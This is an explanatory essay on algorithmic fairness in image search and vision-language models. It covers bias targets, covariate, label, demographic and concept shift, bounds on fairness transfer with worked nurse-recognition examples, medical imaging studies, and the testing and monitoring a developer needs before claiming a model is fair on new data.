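Equal shares are a suitable target for a query such as "smart person", for which there are no workforce statistics and no reason to favour either gender. But the target depends on which groups the tester lists. If a dataset added a non-binary category, equal shares would require a third of the results to show non-binary people.

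Mohsin and colleagues used equal shares for India's 36 states and territories as their standard. By that standard, the five places that dominated searches for "Indian person" appeared about 3.4 times as often as they should have. Those five places had about a third of India's population in the 2011 census, so by a standard based on population they would have appeared only about 1.4 times as often as they should have.

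The pool's own gender shares are the best target for measuring the bias the search itself adds, since a search that ignores gender will roughly match them. But this target accepts any imbalance already in the pool. If photographers mostly took pictures of male doctors, a search for doctors that returns 90% men can get a bias score of 0.

Matching workforce shares makes sense for a user who wants a realistic picture of a profession. It also reproduces today's inequalities in the results, and it requires comparing official statistics with annotators' guesses about strangers in photographs.

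### When the data change

A rule to leave out gender words works for both street scenes and portraits, but it works better in some languages than in others. Microsoft's captioner writes only in English, where "nurse" can refer to anyone. In Spanish, a nurse is usually "enfermero" or "enfermera", so a developer would have to decide what counts as neutral wording. A rule against inferring traits means the same thing for any picture. A rule to use people's own words does too, but it can't produce a description of a stranger in a web photo.

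Accuracy needs more attention on new data. An error is still a mismatch between the caption and the label, but the new pictures may show less of the person, and annotators in another country may use different categories. The developer then has to decide again which traits count as visible and which labels to use.

For image search, a target based on workforce shares needs a new figure for every country and occupation, and one based on the pool's own shares has to be recalculated for each collection. A target of equal shares changes only when the list of groups changes. If a search that ignores gender moves from a pool with 40% women to one with 20%, its MaxSkew measured against equal shares rises from about 0.18 to 0.47, although the search hasn't changed. It stays near 0 when measured against each pool's own shares.

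## Conditions under which fairness carries over to new data

A model can become unfair without changing at all if the pictures change. Suppose a model recognises female nurses in 90% of portraits and 60% of scenes, and male nurses in 80% of both. In an archive where two-thirds of the women's pictures are portraits, the women's rate is:

2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 60% = 80%

The men's rate is also 80%, so the equal-opportunity gap is 0. In a second archive, only one-fifth of the women's pictures are portraits:

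1/5 × 90% + 4/5 × 60% = 66%

The gap between women and men is now 14 points. A developer who tested the model only on the first archive would have called it fair, although it always performed worse for women than for men in scenes and better for women in portraits.

Given the rates for each kind of picture, the women's rate in any mix of these portraits and scenes must lie between 60% and 90%, so the gap can't exceed 20 points. This limit holds only if the new archive contains no other kinds of picture and the model does as well on each kind as before.

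### Four kinds of shift

Let X be the picture, Y the correct label ("nurse" or "not a nurse") and A the person's group. P(Y | X, A) is the probability of each label for a given picture and group. Datasets can then differ in four basic ways:

- covariate shift: P(X | A) changes and P(Y | X, A) stays the same
- label shift: P(Y | A) changes and P(X | Y, A) stays the same
- demographic shift: P(A) changes and P(X, Y | A) stays the same
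- concept shift: P(Y | X, A) changes and P(X | A) stays the same.

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) define covariate and label shift in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. By their definitions, moving from portraits to scenes of the same nurses is a covariate shift, because the inputs change but the people in them are still labelled nurses. If a newspaper's archive contains fewer nurses than a hospital's, but they look the same, that is a label shift. Moving to a military hospital with more male staff would be a demographic shift. If annotators in another country count midwives as nurses, the same pictures get different labels, which is a concept shift.

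Whether a model stays fair on new data depends on how the new data differ from the original data and on how fairness is measured. The table compares the equal-opportunity gap with the gap in "nurse" rates, which is the difference between groups in how often the model answers "nurse", correctly or not.

| Shift | Equal-opportunity gap | Gap in "nurse" rates |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Can change | Can change |
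| Label | Stays the same | Can change |
| Demographic | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Concept | Can change | Stays the same |

These entries follow from conditions listed by Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. The gap in "nurse" rates can't change if each group's pictures keep the same distribution. The equal-opportunity gap can't change if the pictures of nurses and the pictures of non-nurses within each group both keep the same distributions.

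For an example of label shift, take a model that answers "nurse" for 80% of nurses and 10% of other people, whatever their gender. If half of the women and half of the men are nurses, it labels 45% of each gender "nurse". In a new archive, 70% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses:

women: 0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 10% = 59%

men: 0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 10% = 24%

The gap in "nurse" rates has grown from 0 to 35 points, while the equal-opportunity gap is still 0. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that this is nearly unavoidable. A model that does better than chance can't have equal "nurse" rates in both archives unless the changes in the two groups exactly offset each other.

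### Limits on the damage

If a developer can limit the size of the shift, the theory can limit the loss of fairness. The general result from Chen and colleagues is:

gap on new data ≤ gap on source data + the sum over groups of (sensitivity × size of the group's shift)

The developer has to know the largest shift each group could undergo and how fast the gap can grow as the shift grows (the sensitivity). For "nurse" rates under label shift, the sensitivity is the model's "nurse" rate for nurses minus its rate for others, here 80% − 10% = 70 points. The shift is the change in the share of nurses, here 20 points for women and 30 for men. The limit is therefore 0.70 × 20 + 0.70 × 30 = 35 points, which equals the gap in the example.

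The limit is looser when both groups move in the same direction. If the men's share of nurses had risen to 80% instead of falling to 20%, the limit would still be 35 points, but the real gap would be 7 points. The formula also gives a weaker guarantee for more accurate models, because they have a higher sensitivity.

For covariate shift, the theorem compares how common each picture is in the new data and the source data. Let w be that ratio and r the group's "nurse" rate on the source data. Then:

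increase in the gap ≤ the sum over groups of √(r × (1 − r) × variance of w)

In a collection where everyone is a nurse, the "nurse" rate equals the recognition rate, so the theorem applies to the portraits and scenes. Women's portraits become 0.3 times as common and their scenes 2.4 times as common, so w has a variance of 0.98. With r = 0.8 and no change in the men's pictures, the limit is 40 points, while the actual gap is 14. The worst model with the same starting rate would recognise every woman in portraits and 40% in scenes, and its gap would be 28 points. The limit is valid but too loose to be much use to an archivist, who can get a tighter one by measuring accuracy on each kind of picture.

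Chen and colleagues tested their limits on about 1.6 million US census records from 2014 to 2018, using models that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. When they moved a model from 2014 to 2018, the limit overestimated the change in fairness but had the right order of magnitude. When they moved models between states, the limit was useful only for some decision thresholds. Estimating w would be much harder for photographs than for these records, which had ten features each, because hardly any photograph occurs twice.

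Fairness on new data can't be guaranteed without some limit on the shift. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves this by constructing a bad dataset for any model that gives more than one answer and is neither always right nor always wrong. For the nurse model, such a dataset could consist of female nurses it misses and male nurses it recognises, for a gap of 100 points. A dataset this extreme is unlikely in practice, so the proof doesn't predict what will happen on real data, but it does mean that nobody can promise an imperfect model will be fair on every dataset.

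### Equal consistency across groups

Knowing the rates for portraits and scenes doesn't help if the new data contain a kind of picture absent from the training data. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) tested both new kinds of picture and changed proportions of familiar ones, using generated pictures of red and yellow objects. A network trained to recognise shapes equally well in both colours stayed fair when large objects became more common. It did poorly when the training pictures showed only the two smallest sizes and the test pictures included larger ones.

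The researchers also prove that a model stays fair when the mix of picture types changes, provided it is equally accurate for both groups within each type. Their proof assumes that both groups have the same mix, which may not be true in real archives. Suppose a model recognises 90% of nurses in portraits and 60% in scenes, whatever their gender. If one-fifth of the women's pictures and four-fifths of the men's are portraits, it recognises 66% of the women and 84% of the men. To rule out such gaps, the model would also have to be equally accurate on portraits and scenes.

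For unfamiliar pictures, their main theorem relies on transformations, such as rotating or sharpening an image, that don't change the person's group or the correct label. A chain of small transformations might connect a picture in the source dataset to one in the new data. If the model gives the same answer at every step, a correct answer at one end carries over to the other. The theorem makes these assumptions about each combination of label and group, such as female nurses:

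- The combinations don't overlap, and every picture has the same correct label and group in both datasets.
- Any small set of pictures in a combination has a neighbourhood, reached by transformations, that is at least c times as large or covers the whole combination, with c above 3.
- A "teacher" model is wrong on fewer than a third of the pictures in every combination, and its error rates differ by at most γ between combinations.
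- The new model disagrees with the teacher on at most a share μ of the pictures in each combination, where μ is no higher than the teacher's lowest error rate.

The gap, averaged over nurses and non-nurses, then has this limit:

gap ≤ 2 ÷ (c − 1) × (γ + μ + c × R)

R is the inconsistency of the worst combination, the share of its pictures for which a transformation changes the model's answer. If the teacher's highest permitted error rate is e, c also can't exceed 1 ÷ e. With c = 9, γ = 0.04, μ = 0.05 and R = 0.01, the gap is at most 4.5 points. If R rises to 0.05 because the model is less consistent for one group, the limit rises to 13.5 points.

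This guarantee covers an equal mixture of source and new data, so it is weaker for the new data alone. If the gap on the source data is 0, the gap on the new data could be 9 points when the formula gives 4.5. The teacher must also already be accurate and fair on the new data, which is what the developer is trying to achieve. An and colleagues acknowledge that no such teacher is available in practice, so they use the model as its own teacher, updating the teacher after every round.

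The test used a gender classifier, with UTKFace as the source data and FairFace as the new data. The table shows the gaps between two race groups in percentage points.

| Training | UTKFace accuracy | UTKFace gap | FairFace accuracy | FairFace gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 4.8 | 74.5% | 9.9 |
| Fairness training on UTKFace | 93.2% | 2.4 | 74.4% | 9.8 |
| The same, plus consistency | 96.6% | 2.2 | 83.9% | 9.3 |
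| The same, plus balanced consistency | 96.1% | 2.6 | 85.5% | 5.7 |

Fairness training halved the gap on UTKFace but did not reduce it on FairFace. Rewarding consistent answers made the model more accurate on FairFace but barely narrowed the gap. The gap shrank clearly only when training gave more weight to combinations in which the teacher was confident about few pictures.

The classifier was an ordinary image network, not a vision-language model, and both collections consist of faces. Image transformations such as shrinking or rotating could plausibly connect one face collection to another. Connecting portraits to street scenes is harder because these transformations don't add shopfronts, uniforms or crowds.

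### Several shifts at once

These theorems mostly deal with one kind of shift at a time. Schrouff and colleagues found that real medical data changed in several ways at once, which they call a compound shift. They trained a model to recognise skin conditions in photographs from 17 clinical sites in two US states and tested it on patients in Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups grew from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points.

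To find out why, they compared the two datasets one variable at a time, adjusting for the variables that influence each one. The Colombian patients were older than the US patients. Three skin conditions differed in frequency even after adjustment for age and sex, and the images differed even after further adjustment for the skin condition. For instance, older women with one type of skin growth had a median of five photographs per case in Colombia and three in the US. The datasets met none of the requirements that guarantee fairness will carry over.

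Correcting the model on the source data can then make it less fair on new data. In a second experiment, Schrouff and colleagues used records from general intensive care units to predict which patients would stay longer than three days. The accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both the general units and specialised cardiac units. A correction for age cut the gap to 0.8 points in the general units but raised it to 11.4 in the cardiac units. One likely reason is that the original model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units, but more accurate for them in the cardiac units.

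Simpler remedies fail for related reasons. Reweighting the source data to match the new patients' ages would not remove the differences in diseases and images. Using only inputs whose relationship to the outcome is stable would have left the intensive care model with no inputs. Chen and colleagues also point out that limits for separate shifts can't be added up without information about the stages in between.

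Moving from FairFace to FACET is also a compound shift, because the type of image, the share of women and the group labels all change. A method that handles only one of these changes could still fail.

### Fairness at new hospitals

The largest study of fairness at new sites also comes from medicine. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the diagnosis, the protected attribute, the training method and the settings. They then tested the models on X-rays from Spain, Vietnam and elsewhere in the US. They measured fairness by comparing how often each group was subject to the errors most likely to delay treatment, such as a missed disease.

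Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness in Boston was a far less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and protected attribute, the correlation between the two was negative in five and weakly positive in three. It reached 0.98 for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, but was −0.50 for gaps by sex and race in detecting a collapsed lung. For collapsed lung, choosing the model that was fairest by sex and race in Boston would tend to give other hospitals a less fair one.

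The researchers then compared ways of choosing a model using only the Boston data, across 42 combinations of new dataset, diagnosis and attribute. Models whose internal representations contained the least information about the patient's group were, on average, fairer at new sites than models with the smallest fairness gaps in Boston. The training method that did best was one that trained the network to remove information about the patient's group from its representations.

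A theoretical result helps explain why hiding the group might be useful only at new sites. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) assume that an ideally trained model uses group information only if it helps to predict the labels. Removing that information must then make the model predict less well on data with the same distribution. Removal can be harmless only if the link between group and label is absent from the new data. Meeting this necessary condition doesn't guarantee that hiding the group will work at any particular hospital.

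These findings also qualify the case against removing a trait. Yang and colleagues hid the group while training the whole network, so the network could learn other evidence of disease. Deleting a direction from a finished CLIP embedding does not allow the model to learn such evidence.

These were image classifiers, and *Cross-modal Bias in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work on bias in medical AI does not directly address models that combine images and text. There is less evidence on CLIP-style models, but it suggests the same conclusion. In the comparison by Han and colleagues, *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* raised age MaxSkew from 0.421 to 0.578 on UTKFace and from 0.657 to 0.777 on FairFace. On FACET's scenes it lowered the score from 0.744 to 0.635, the only clear improvement among the methods tested, so a developer who chose a method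 based on the face results would have rejected it.

Lian and colleagues obtained a similar result with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The table shows the largest equal-opportunity gap on each dataset, in points, and the F1 score on FACET. PRISM-mini is a variant of PRISM.

| Method | CelebA, largest gap | FACET, largest gap | FACET, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 30.0 | 48.9 | 59.2 |
| SFID | 24.9 | 47.2 | 50.8 |
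| FairerCLIP | 21.4 | 47.2 | 50.7 |
| PRISM | 21.8 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| PRISM-mini | 24.9 | 46.6 | 49.2 |

FairerCLIP narrowed the largest gap by 8.6 points on CelebA but by only 1.7 on FACET. PRISM-mini tied for the smallest improvement on CelebA but had the largest on FACET. All four methods lowered F1 on FACET by at least 8 points while narrowing the largest gap by only 1 to 2 points.

### What a developer would have to do

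A developer who wants to claim that a model is fair on new data should first state which measure of fairness they mean, because different measures hold under different changes in the data. If a model recognizes nurses equally well in each group, that can remain true when the proportion of nurses changes. If it labels an equal share of each group as nurses, that usually won't remain true. The measure should also concern the task people use the model for. In the FairCLIP replication by Bakker and colleagues, closer match scores between groups did not reliably produce fairer diagnoses. Choosing a measure commits the developer to one idea of fairness and leaves some users dissatisfied.

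The target also needs a minimum accuracy. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* tested its image correction at several strengths. Raising the strength from 0.6 to 1 lowered the bias score (MaxSkew) on FairFace from 0.142 to 0.106, but accuracy on an object-recognition test fell from 97.5% to 59.1%. Selecting by bias score alone would have favored strength 1 despite this loss of accuracy.

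The claim should then state the range of shifts it covers, such as portraits and workplace scenes of adults, in any mix, from certain countries. Within that range, the nurse model's gap is at most 20 points, whereas a claim without a range would guarantee no useful limit. For chat models, the range should include the wording of the prompt. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, changing the patient's stated race and sex. It found ten significant differences in accuracy between groups with a basic prompt and none when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A lack of significant differences doesn't prove equal accuracy, but an audit with one prompt clearly can't establish fairness with another. Stating a range makes the claim narrower, and the developer has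 to test again before using the model outside that range.

Within that range, performance should be equal for each kind of picture, since an average can hide gaps in opposite directions. The experiment with coloured objects supports this for changes in the mix of familiar pictures. The main difficulty is getting enough labelled data. If the true recognition rates are 66% and 80%, measuring the gap to within 5 points takes about 590 nurses of each gender for each kind of picture. Covering FACET's 52 occupations and pastimes in both portraits and scenes would take about 123,000 labelled people, more than twice as many as FACET contains. Making the model worse for the group it serves better can also produce equality. Lowering the recognition of male nurses in scenes from 80% to 60% would close that gap without improving the recognition of female nurses.

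Tests on unseen kinds of data are also needed, and the hospital results are the best evidence for this. Accuracy itself can drop sharply at a new site. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a review, reports losses of up to 24% in specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears. Several new datasets are better than one, because a method can do well on a single dataset by luck. New datasets are expensive to collect, however, and each stops being unseen once a developer uses it to choose settings. An and colleagues, for example, used labelled FairFace pictures to select their final model, so their FairFace results don't show how it would do on a third dataset. Changing the backgrounds of images in a controlled way is a cheaper supplement, but it can't reproduce every difference between two datasets.

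All these tests require group labels or a substitute for them. An and colleagues needed race labels for the new pictures to balance consistency between groups. Estimated labels can work, as they did when test-time adaptation balanced gender on FACET, but they can also make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose a classifier misjudges the gender of 10% of women and 10% of men, the groups are equally large, and its mistakes are unrelated to whether the model recognises the person. A real gap of 14 points then looks like 11.2 points, and if the classifier misjudges 30% of each group, it looks like 5.6. Labels from annotators reduce this problem more for gender than for ethnicity, where annotators often disagree, and collecting either kind of label raises privacy concerns.

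Monitoring a model in use can catch shifts that its developer didn't expect. Schrouff and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both recommend it, though neither study tested whether it reduces harm. It can at least show which group the model serves worse. When Yang and colleagues moved a model from a Californian X-ray collection to the Boston one, the rate at which it wrongly declared sick patients healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. The model had been nearly equal for women and men before the move but failed women more often afterwards, and the separate results for each sex showed that a remedy should focus on women.

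The main cost of monitoring is a steady supply of newly labelled pictures. With 100 nurses of each gender per check, the margin of error on a 14-point gap is about 12 points, so small changes would go unnoticed. Asiaee and Aryan show how to avoid labelling when only the frequency of the labels changes and the groups are known. If a model answers "nurse" for 80% of nurses and 10% of others, and now does so for 59% of women, the share of nurses among them must be:

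(59 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10) = 70%

The developer can then calculate how often a "nurse" label is correct without checking any new pictures. But the method assumes that nurses are as easy to recognise as before. If the new pictures are mostly scenes and the model recognises only 66% of the female nurses, it labels about 49% of the women "nurse". The same formula then estimates that 56% of the women are nurses, so the developer would conclude that fewer of the women are nurses and miss that the model had become worse at recognising them.
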